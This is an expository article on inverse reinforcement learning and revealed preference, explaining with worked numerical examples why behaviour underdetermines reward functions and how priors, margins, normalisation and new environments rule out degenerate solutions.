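# Degenerate solutions when preferences are inferred from behaviour, and how priors rule them out

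## How preferences are inferred from behaviour and what makes a solution degenerate

Inferring what an agent wants from what it does is an old problem with several names. Economists call it revealed preference, and since the 1980s they have fitted models of dynamic discrete choice, in which people choose repeatedly and take the future into account. Machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning and try to recover the goal behind a set of demonstrations, often because nobody can write that goal down directly. Cognitive scientists call it inverse planning and study how people infer each other's goals. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the work in economics and machine learning. They find that the two fields began separately but reached similar equations and the same obstacle, which is that many different goals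 can explain the same behaviour.

Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour because a choice has several causes and an observer sees only the choice. Suppose Anna takes the chocolate cake at the office canteen and leaves the apple. The natural explanation is that she prefers cake, but she may also have thought the apple was rotten, grabbed whatever was nearest, or given in after resolving that morning to give up cake. Or she may dislike cake and reliably pick what she likes least. This last explanation fits her choice exactly as well as the natural one, and it would fit all her later choices equally well. Most people would rightly dismiss it, but nothing in Anna's behaviour gives them grounds to do so.

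### The parts of the model

Both fields usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent moves from state to state and takes an action in each. These are its parts, with invented numbers for Anna's lunch.

- A state s is a situation the agent can be in: Anna at the counter, Anna at her desk feeling fresh, Anna at her desk feeling sluggish.
- An action a is something she can do there, such as taking the cake.
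- The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Cake makes Anna sluggish half the time. The apple never does.
- A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that she takes action a in state s.
- A reward function R gives a number R(s, a) for how much she wants each action in each state. Say 3 for cake, 1 for the apple, −2 for a sluggish afternoon and 0 for a fresh one.
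- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies reward that comes one step later. Say 0.9.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a human being as a planner-reward pair (p, R), where the planner p contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) counts a planner as rational if it returns the best available policy for every reward function, and as irrational if it falls short for at least one. It builds irrational planners by changing one part of the calculation at a time: adding noise to the choice of the best action, making transition probabilities too optimistic, distorting the perception of gains and losses, or shortening the planning horizon.

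To choose well, Anna has to count what comes after the cake. The value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and choosing well from then on. For cake this comes to 3 + 0.9 × ½ × (−2) = 2.1. For the apple it is 1. A perfectly rational Anna would take cake every day. Real people vary, so most work assumes noisy rationality instead, under which better actions are more likely but not certain:

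π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

Here the sum runs over all available actions b, and the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. With τ = 1, Anna takes cake with probability exp(2.1) / (exp(2.1) + exp(1)) = 8.17 / 10.88, or about 75%. At τ = 0.5 the figure rises to 90%, and at τ = 10 it falls to 53%, close to a coin toss. (Notation differs between authors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply by a number β where this formula divides by τ, and they call β the temperature, so for them a higher temperature means less random choice.)

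Researchers derive this formula, the most standard in the field, from different assumptions about why Anna's choices vary. Economists assume that she always takes what is best for her, where "best" includes passing whims that she feels and no observer sees. In machine learning, some methods treat the randomness as error and others as a taste for random behaviour in its own right. The quarter of days on which she eats an apple are therefore mistakes if the randomness is error, but good decisions if she is following a whim, and the formula is the same in both cases. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travel decisions, notes more generally that two methods may generate the same policy even though the reward and the shocks around it mean different things in each.

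### Inferring wants and ways of choosing together

Let D be the record of what Anna did, and let θ stand for everything else that shapes her choices: her temperature, her discount factor, her beliefs about what cake does to her, or the whole planner if that is in doubt. Bayes' rule for both unknowns at once is

P(R, θ | D) ∝ P(D | R, θ) P(R, θ)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of an explanation given the observed behaviour. The right side contains the likelihood, which is the probability of that behaviour if the explanation is true, and the prior, which is the probability of the explanation before the behaviour was observed. If Anna takes cake on k days out of n, the explanation with the numbers above has a likelihood of 0.75^k × 0.25^(n − k).

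Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer cannot infer R while ignoring θ. The likelihood of a policy given only a reward function is an average over planners, weighted by their prior probabilities, so it is undefined until someone supplies those probabilities. An observer who claims to infer only preferences has in effect assigned all the prior probability to a single planner.

Now take two explanations, E₁ and E₂, each a reward function together with a θ. Write Bayes' rule for both and divide one by the other. The constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

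P(E₁ | D) / P(E₂ | D) = [P(D | E₁) / P(D | E₂)] × [P(E₁) / P(E₂)]

If the data are equally likely under both explanations, the first bracket equals 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they assign the same probability to any behaviour that could occur in the setting, the bracket is 1 for every possible record, so collecting more data can't change the odds.

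Suppose Anna either likes cake or dislikes it, and always chooses either what she likes best or what she likes least. An observer has no idea about her tastes (50% each way) but is 99% sure that she chooses well. The observer therefore starts with a probability of 49.5% that she likes cake and chooses well, and 0.5% that she dislikes cake and chooses badly, a ratio of 99 to 1. When Anna chooses cake over the apple, this rules out the other two combinations, which predicted the apple. The observer is now 99% sure that she likes cake, and will still be 99% sure after she has chosen it a million times, because both remaining combinations predict cake every time.

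The jump from 50% to 99% on a single slice is partly learning from data, but its size comes entirely from the observer's opinion of Anna's competence. If the observer had thought good and bad choosing equally likely, the belief that she likes cake would have stayed at 50% through all million choices. Making her choices noisy doesn't help either. If we reverse the sign of every reward and assume she leans towards the worse option as strongly as she leaned towards the better one, the probability of cake is still 75% each day.

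Enough data can separate two explanations whose predictions differ even slightly. Suppose one explanation gives Anna a 75% chance of taking cake and another gives her 74%. If she takes it on 750,000 days in a million, the likelihood ratio is close to 10 to the power 114 in favour of the first, which outweighs any reasonable prior. The usual reassurance about Bayesian methods, that enough data will wash out the prior, therefore holds only between explanations that predict different behaviour. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations with causal models. The posterior odds between two models that observation cannot separate settled at a constant set by the priors, while the probability of a model that observation can single out went to 1.

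Statisticians have argued for half a century about how much this matters. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, recall Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that such cases cause no real difficulty for a Bayesian, since a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) always yields a well-defined posterior. This is true, but it guarantees only that the posterior can be calculated. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, replied that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is the same as the prior. An observer cannot avoid choosing between equivalent explanations by spreading belief evenly over an infinite range of them. Such a prior does not add up to 1, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows that the joint posterior is proper only if the prior over the undetermined part, given the rest,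 is proper.

### Identifiability and degeneracy

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. In Florens and Simoni's exact definition, a function of the unknowns is identified if it takes the same value for any two observationally equivalent explanations. The test applies to one quantity at a time, so a model can identify some quantities but not others. For example, the probability that Anna takes cake is identifiable, but whether she likes cake is not if the observer allows for people who always choose what they like least.

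Counting parameters suggests that a policy contains too little information to determine the reward function. With ten states and three actions in each, a policy has 20 free numbers, because the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. A reward function has 30, and unknown beliefs or discounting would add more. Under noisy rationality, as Rawat and Rust show, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between the values of the two actions, in units of the temperature, but not the values themselves. The temperature is also uncertain, so the scale of the rewards is undetermined too. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem from econometrics that, under the same choice model and with known transition probabilities and discount factor, behaviour fixes the reward function only up to an adjustment that depends on the state.

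An observer who knows that τ = 1 can infer from Anna's 75% chance of choosing cake that this choice is worth 1.1 more to her than choosing the apple. Suppose the apple has a reward of 1 and a fresh afternoon has a reward of 0. Anna might dislike sluggishness, with a reward of 3 for cake and −2 for sluggishness. She might be indifferent to it, with rewards of 2.1 and 0, or like it, with rewards of 1.2 and 2. All three sets of rewards give the same difference between cake and apple, and therefore the same policy.

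None of the three explanations is absurd, so they show ordinary ambiguity rather than degeneracy. A degenerate solution fits the behaviour but carries no reliable information about preferences, either because the planner or the reward function alone accounts for all the behaviour, or because errors in the two cancel. Anna might want nothing at all and have a planner that reaches for cake whatever the reward function. She might want each act she performed for its own sake. Or she might want the opposite of what her behaviour suggests and err every time. Likelihood cannot be used to rule out these solutions, because they fit as well as the truth does and, on a finite record, sometimes better. Calling one of them degenerate is a judgement about what an explanation in terms of preferences is for.

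### Choosing among equivalent explanations

Since the likelihood cannot choose, something else has to. The literature uses several devices for this, and it does not always keep them apart.

A prior, such as the observer's 99% confidence in Anna's competence, makes some explanations less probable than others without excluding any. The observer can't justify that confidence just by watching what other people choose for lunch, because interpreting their choices also requires an assumption about their competence. The confidence ultimately rests on a view of what counts as a sensible preference or a reasonable choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which observation alone cannot provide, and compare the situation to David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is".

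A hard constraint gives the excluded explanations a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about consequences match the actual transition probabilities. Under this assumption, Anna knows what cake does to her afternoons. If she has never noticed the connection, her 75% reflects only her taste for the cake, which is then worth 2.1 to her. An observer who is sure that she minds sluggishness at −2 and that she sees it coming will instead infer that the cake is worth 3. This error is due to misspecification, which means that the model's assumptions exclude the true explanation. Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

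Normalisation fixes an undetermined number by convention, as a map-maker sets sea level at zero, but the choice can imply something false about the agent. A common form in econometrics sets the reward of one "anchor" action to a known value in every state. If we set the apple to 0, and the afternoon to 0 whether Anna is fresh or sluggish, cake comes out at exactly 1.1 and the fit is perfect. But this implies that Anna does not mind being sluggish, which may be false. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which relies on a different normalisation, acknowledges that when the behavioural model is wrong, the reward it selects need not be the agent's. A normalisation is harmless only for questions that have the same answer under every equivalent explanation.

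Unlike the other devices, new kinds of data change which explanations are equivalent. Suppose the canteen switches to a recipe that makes nobody sluggish. If Anna minds sluggishness, she now takes cake 88% of the time. If she is indifferent to it, she stays at 75%, and if she enjoyed being drowsy, she falls to 55%. A few hundred lunches would distinguish these three cases. Rawat and Rust cite a general proof that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can determine the reward function up to a constant. But that proof assumes the planner is known. If Anna instead dislikes everything she seems to like and tends to choose the worse option, she also moves to 88% under the new recipe. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing an agent in more environments need not remove this sort of ambiguity. Asking Anna what she wants also requires an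 assumption about how her answers relate to her preferences, because answering is itself behaviour.

### When the ambiguity matters

Someone who only wants to predict what Anna will have for lunch tomorrow does not need to identify her true preferences. Equivalent explanations agree about her behaviour by definition, so any of them will work, as will a tally of her past lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann base their argument on the extreme case of an observer who already knows the policy perfectly. This observer can learn nothing more by watching, yet still cannot determine the reward function. A guess about preferences may help prediction when data are scarce, since a goal is often much shorter to describe than what someone does in every state, but the guess does not have to be true to help.

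Skalse and Abate define an application as tolerating the ambiguity in a data source if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same result. They show that under the standard models, which assume optimal or noisily optimal choice, the ambiguity does no harm if the inferred reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but they cannot guarantee this in a new environment. This may partly explain why the methods do well in practice. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a route-planning model for Google Maps that was fitted to 110 million trips and whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The model recommends routes on much the same roads where it learned.

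Prediction is harder when the world changes, as the new cake recipe showed. Three explanations that matched on every past lunch gave 88%, 75% and 55% once the consequences of cake had changed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have varied too little for past behaviour to show what a cut would do. Economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want and used that to predict how they would respond. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, increase revenue from cars and reduce emissions. "Better off" is a statement about welfare, which cannot be inferred from purchases without some assumption about what the buyers wanted. The same survey cites work showing that all the equivalent explanations give the same predictions for important classes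 of counterfactual, but one has to check which ones.

Helping people is the most demanding use of inferred preferences. *What is ambitious value learning?* observes that a system that imitates people can at best match them. Doing better on their behalf requires knowing what they were trying to achieve, and that requires identifying which of their choices were mistakes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano describes the difficulty as separating the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part, and he urges researchers to model mistakes with particular care when they want a policy better than the one they observe.

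Suppose a colleague offers to fetch Anna's lunch. The colleague should bring cake if Anna likes it and chooses well, but the apple if she dislikes cake and always picks what she likes least. At prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the first explanation, cake is the better choice unless unwanted cake would harm her more than 99 times as much as welcome cake would benefit her. This threshold is just the prior odds, so watching her choose another million lunches would not change it.

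## A constant reward that makes every action optimal

In the simplest version of the problem, only the reward is unknown. Ng and Russell (2000), who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent chooses optimally and that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and, in the easiest case, the agent's whole policy. Even then, a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere.

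### Why zero satisfies every condition

Suppose Anna spends her Saturdays in four places: the park, her flat, a café and the library. Every hour she can stay where she is or move to any of the others. She always goes straight to the park and stays there. Ng and Russell attach rewards to states rather than to actions, so R(s) is what an hour in place s is worth to her, and R is the list of all four numbers.

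Her policy is optimal if no single departure from it would ever pay. She collects R(s) for the current hour whatever she does next, so only the value of the next place matters. Write P_π for the table of transition probabilities under her policy and P_a for the table if she took action a everywhere. The values of the four places satisfy V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal exactly when P_πV is at least as large as P_aV in every state, whatever the action a:

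(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

If R = 0, the left side is zero. The condition only requires the left side not to be negative, so R = 0 satisfies it for every policy in every environment. A reward of 7 everywhere also satisfies it, because every place then has the same value, 7/(1 − γ), and Anna loses nothing by choosing one over another.

Anna's policy is optimal if R(park) is at least as large as each of the other three rewards. If she goes to the café for an hour, she is back in the park an hour later, so the detour replaces one hour in the park with one hour in the café. Rewards of 10 for the park and 0 elsewhere satisfy this condition, and so do rewards of 10 for the park and 9.99 elsewhere. Requiring a strict inequality would exclude the all-zero reward, but it would still allow 0.001 for the park and 0 elsewhere, and it would wrongly exclude agents who have two equally good actions.

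### The margin criterion

Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, from all the rewards that pass, the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form of this criterion. Choose R to maximise

Σ_s { min_{a ≠ π(s)} [P_π(s) − P_a(s)](I − γP_π)⁻¹R − λ|R(s)| }

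subject to the optimality conditions and a bound |R(s)| ≤ R_max. Here P_π(s) and P_a(s) are the rows of the two tables for state s. Everything in the problem can be written with linear expressions, so a standard linear programming solver finds the answer quickly.

The minimum selects the next-best action in each state, and the expression inside it is the margin by which the agent's own action beats that alternative. A reward of zero in every state gives a total of zero, because no action then beats any other. The bound on rewards is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every margin, so without it the total could grow without limit. The last term subtracts λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, which favours sparse reward functions, where most states have a reward of exactly zero.

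With R_max = 10, the margin in each of Anna's four places is R(park) minus the largest of the other rewards. Starting from zero, raising the park's reward by 1 adds 4 to the total margin and increases the penalty by λ. Lowering the other three rewards by 1 each also adds 4, but increases the penalty by 3λ. The solution therefore depends on λ as follows.

| Penalty λ | Park | Flat, café and library |
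|---|---|---|
| below 4/3 | 10 | −10 each |
| between 4/3 and 4 | 10 | 0 each |
| above 4 | 0 | 0 each |

A large enough penalty brings back the solution that the programme was meant to exclude, and nothing in Anna's behaviour indicates how large λ should be. At any λ below 4, the park gets a reward of 10 whether Anna adores it or barely prefers it to the café, so the size of the reward doesn't show how strong her preference is.

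Amin and Singh measured how far off such answers can be. They simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They applied the margin criterion to behaviour in one maze at a time, trying 100 random mazes and ten values of λ. Even the best combination of maze and λ left an error of more than 5 in the worst-estimated square.

### Permitting behaviour and predicting it

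The optimality conditions test only whether a policy is among the best available. Under a constant reward, every policy is optimal, so Anna's behaviour satisfies the conditions whatever she does. Ten straight hours in the library would have satisfied them too. To assign her behaviour a probability, the observer also needs a rule for how she chooses between equally good actions.

Suppose she breaks ties at random. Under a constant reward, she chooses each of her four options with probability 1/4, so the probability that she chooses the park ten times in a row is (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the park is strictly the best option and she chooses optimally, that probability is 1. Ten such choices therefore favour the explanation that she prefers the park by more than a million to one, and only an extreme prior could outweigh them. Once the choice rule is fixed, an observer can use her behaviour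 to distinguish the two explanations.

An observer can instead keep the zero reward by changing the tie-breaking rule so that Anna goes to the park whenever she is indifferent. That reward then predicts her Saturday choices perfectly, but only because the behaviour is now built into the planner. The observer can make this change when the planner is unknown as well as the reward. The assumption of random tie-breaking can also be wrong. If Anna has no preference and goes to the park out of habit, an observer who makes that assumption will become almost certain that she prefers the park.

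### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the agent never errs. They use the noisy rationality formula as their likelihood, so the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(αQ), where α = 1/τ is the observer's confidence that the agent picks good actions. They also assume that the agent's policy does not change over time, so the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its choices.

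If α = 1, γ = 0.9, and the park is worth 5 to Anna and the other places 0, going to the park is worth 4.5 more than any alternative, and she goes there about 97% of the time. The probability that she chooses the park ten times in a row is 72%, roughly 750,000 times the probability under a constant reward.

The likelihood still leaves many rewards possible, and Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors for weighing them. With no prior opinion, an observer can use a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max. If most states probably matter little, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior concentrates belief near zero. For tasks with a goal, where a few states are very good and the rest are not, they suggest a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range. They also built a prior for adventure games in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, since whether a door is locked hardly matters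 once the player has the treasure. A flat prior with no bound, which they also mention, fails for Anna because her ten choices become ever more probable as the park's reward grows, so the posterior would not add up to 1. The bound in the linear programme also stops the reward from growing without limit.

Ramachandran and Amir state that when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. That prior is proportional to exp(−|R(s)|/2σ) in each state, where σ sets how widely the rewards spread. Up to a constant, its logarithm is −|R(s)|/2σ, which is the penalty term in the linear programme with 1/2σ in place of λ. Penalising large rewards therefore amounts to a belief about what agents want, namely that large rewards are less probable than small ones.

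The margin corresponds more loosely to the log-likelihood, and the paper gives no proof. The log-likelihood of one choice is −log(1 + Σ exp(−α × gap)), where the sum runs over the rejected actions and each gap is the amount by which the chosen action beats one of them. It rises as the gaps widen, but levels off. For Anna, widening the gaps from 0 to 4.5 raises it from −1.39 to −0.03, and widening them further can add at most another 0.03. The linear programme's objective rises by the same amount for every extra unit of margin, so its solutions reach the bound.

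A Laplacian prior can also make the zero reward the most probable, but more data can outweigh the prior because the competing rewards predict different behaviour. With σ = 0.05, each unit of reward lowers the log prior by 10. After Anna's ten choices, raising the park's reward above zero increases the log-likelihood by at most 6.75 per unit, so the most probable reward is zero everywhere. After twenty choices, the increase is up to 13.5 per unit, and the most probable reward for the park is about 1.

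Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean of the posterior to the single most probable reward, because the posterior often has several separate peaks. They prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss from acting on an uncertain estimate. They tested this on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies were substantially closer to optimal. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution but used a uniform prior to infer them, so the method did not depend on having exactly the right prior.

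### What maximum entropy settles

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different kind of data. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f. A learner who matches the demonstrators' average feature counts earns the same reward as they do, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over paths have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the averages allow:

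P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f)

This makes paths with equal reward equally likely and paths with higher reward exponentially more likely. All-zero weights make every path equally likely, so they fit the demonstrations only if the demonstrators' feature counts match those expected from choosing paths uniformly at random.

Under a constant reward, the maximum entropy rule predicts different behaviour from Ramachandran and Amir's. For example, three equally good routes might run from A to B, two of which share their first road. Under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, a driver chooses at random between equally good roads at each junction, so the separate route has a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third, so two-thirds of drivers take the shared road. An observer who sees that split could conclude that drivers are indifferent if they assume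 maximum entropy, or that drivers like the shared road if they assume Ramachandran and Amir's rule.

The researchers fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, its most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.3% for the choice-by-choice rule and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. These gains in prediction are modest, and they don't establish whether the fitted weights are what the drivers cared about.

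Maximum entropy does not settle that question. If the features are Anna's hours in each of the four places, adding the same number to all four weights does not change the policy, because every Saturday of a given length gains the same amount of reward. Other changes to the reward, including reward shaping, can also leave the policy unchanged.

The 2008 method also relies on an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart's 2010 version, explained in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), handles uncertain outcomes correctly by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what has happened so far. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives the resulting rule for an agent that receives a bonus for varied behaviour. Choice probabilities are again proportional to exp(Q), but the value of a state becomes log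 Σ exp(Q(s, a)) instead of the value of its best action. Even with this exact model, behaviour in one environment under one discount factor doesn't determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that adding behaviour under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can determine the reward up to a constant.

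### What further environments resolve

Amin and Singh return to perfectly optimal agents and ask which ambiguities an observer could remove by changing the environment. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't affect any optimal policy, so no experiment can detect either change. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They remove it by rescaling every reward function to range from 0 to 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

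Amin and Singh group the constant reward with rewards that differ only in their units, because it too passes the optimality conditions in every experiment. The grouping is awkward, since an agent with a constant reward has no preferences and, by their own definition, is not behaviourally equivalent to an agent that has them. An indifferent agent may still behave exactly like one with preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would have to misjudge others. Amin and Singh therefore require the right answer only when the true reward is not constant, and remark that observers usually believe this about the agents they study. That belief is a prior that their method cannot check. Assuming that indifferent agents break ties at random would make it testable.

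Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains because the observer has not yet seen the agent act in an environment that would resolve it. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. Suppose the observer adds walls until x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, y must be worth something to it, and the distances limit how much.

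An observer who can choose the transition probabilities can remove this ambiguity to any desired precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first compares places in pairs to find the agent's best and worst, which for Anna might be the park and the library. The observer then offers her a choice between staying in the café for good and taking a shuttle that leaves her for good at the park with probability 0.7 or at the library with probability 0.3. If she is indifferent, the café is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If not, the observer adjusts the odds and tries again, halving the range of possible values each time. The same experiments also measure the value of her flat. For four places and an accuracy of 0.01, eleven experiments are enough. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

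Amin and Singh concede that such control is unrealistic, and they also study observers who can choose only from a limited set of environments. Many observers have only a fixed record of behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) follows more recent work that estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with such a record and leaves the choice among them for later. For Anna's Saturdays, the set contains every reward function that ranks no place above the park, including the one that is zero everywhere.

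## A reward that only restates the observed behaviour

A constant reward is easy to rule out once the observer has fixed how Anna chooses between equally good actions, because it then predicts random behaviour. Another empty reward, which gives each action the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, passes that test because it fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. The problem is best known from dynamic discrete choice, where a typical case is a fleet manager deciding whether to replace a bus engine or keep running it.

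### The soft Bellman equation

In these models, Anna's private whims are a term ε(a) that adds to the value of action a on one occasion only. She takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Without the whims, the model would predict that everyone in the same state does the same thing, and a single exception would refute it. Economists usually assume that the whims are independent draws from an extreme value distribution with mean zero, which yields exactly the noisy rationality formula, with τ as the spread of the whims.

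Anna will have whims tomorrow too, so a state is worth more to her than the best action there is worth on average:

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

With τ = 1 and two actions that are each worth 0 on average, the state is worth log 2, or about 0.69, because she can take whichever one appeals to her more that day. Putting this V into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) τ log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)/τ)

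The equation is "soft" because it replaces the maximum over actions with a log-sum, which approaches that maximum as τ shrinks to zero. For any reward function, transition probabilities and discount factor, the equation has exactly one solution, which gives the choice probabilities π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

### The log-policy reward

Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, set τ = 1, and define

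R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Suppose every state has a value of zero. Future states then add nothing to the value of any action, so Q(s, a) equals the reward, log π(a | s). The value of a state is log Σ exp(log π(a | s)) = log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, which matches the assumption. The equation has only one solution, so every state's value must be zero. The choice probabilities are therefore exp(log π(a | s) − 0) = π(a | s), the policy we started with. Rawat and Rust call this reward a "trivial estimator".

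The discount factor and the transition probabilities only multiply V in the equation, and V is zero. The log-policy reward therefore fits Anna's behaviour whatever her discount factor is and whatever she believes about where her actions lead.

Suppose she turns left at a junction on 90% of mornings and right on 10%. Her log-policy rewards are −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right, an average of −0.33 per morning. She turns right only when she has a strong whim to do so, and the whims behind her choices are worth 0.33 on average, which offsets the negative rewards. Every state therefore has a value of zero, so an agent with these rewards has no reason to plan. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted in this way, since they assume that choice probabilities depend only on immediate rewards.

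With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities. The rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor together make 1 + |S|²|A| unknowns. (Rawat and Rust print a larger total, but the conclusion is the same.) With ten states and three actions, there are 301 unknowns and only 20 independent probabilities to infer them from. Economists usually estimate the transition probabilities from records, assuming rational expectations, and take the discount factor as known. That leaves 30 unknown rewards, a shortfall of ten, or one per state.

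### When the bakery moves

Suppose Anna turns left because there is a bakery on that side. The turn itself is worth 0 to her, reaching the bakery is worth 2.44, and reaching the plain street on the right is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20 and turning right is worth 0, which gives the 90% that the observer sees. From either street she walks on to the office, and her choice has no further effect on her reward.

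Now the bakery moves to the right-hand street. In the model, this changes the transition probabilities, so that turning right leads to the bakery and turning left to the plain street. Anna's true rewards now give a 10% chance of turning left, but the log-policy reward still gives 90%, because it represents her liking for bread as a reward for turning left. The bakery itself has a log-policy reward of log 1 = 0, since walking on is her only action there.

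An observer who simply counted her left turns would make the same mistake, so the log-policy reward adds nothing to a tally.

### Potential shaping

Between Anna's true reward and the log-policy reward lies a whole family of others that fit equally well. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) for moving to s′ and loses Φ(s′) when she leaves it one step later. After discounting, the two cancel. Over any long path, only −Φ for the starting state remains, and she can't change that, so her policy is the same under R′ as under R. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this change, known as potential shaping, in a study of how to alter a reward function without altering the best policy.

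If the potential is the value function V, R′ becomes Q(s, a) − V(s), which is log π(a | s) when τ = 1. The log-policy reward is thus the true reward reshaped so that the immediate reward for each action already accounts for its long-term consequences.

Giving the bakery a potential and every other place a potential of zero shifts Anna's reward from the bakery to the turn:

| Potential of the bakery | Reward for turning left | Reward at the bakery | Left turns before the move | Left turns after the move |
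|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 90% | 50% |
| 2.44 | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Potentials outside this range can bring the prediction arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%, so her past choices alone put no limits on what she will do after the move.

Rawat and Rust trace the proof that behaviour does not determine the reward to several works, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar also established that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity. With transition probabilities and discount factor fixed, two reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy only if they differ by a potential. Cao and colleagues state the result this way: for any policy and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both. This matches the count above, because the ten missing numbers are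 the values of the ten states. Setting them all to zero gives the log-policy reward.

This holds for noisily rational agents. The family is larger for perfectly rational agents, because the observer sees only which action is best, not by how much.

### Fixing the reward of one action

The classic remedy in econometrics, an anchor action of known reward, supplies the missing number for each state. If the anchor's reward is zero, the value of a state satisfies

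V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′)

The values are the only unknowns in this equation, and it has one solution. Adding log π(a | s) to V(s) gives Q(s, a), and subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives the reward.

Suppose Anna can either buy bread at the bakery or walk past, and she walks past on 8.7% of visits. The observer assumes that walking past, turning right, and walking down the plain street are each worth 0. The value of being at the bakery is then −log 0.087 = 2.44, which fully explains her tendency to turn left. The observer therefore gives the left turn itself a reward of 0, and correctly predicts 10% after the move.

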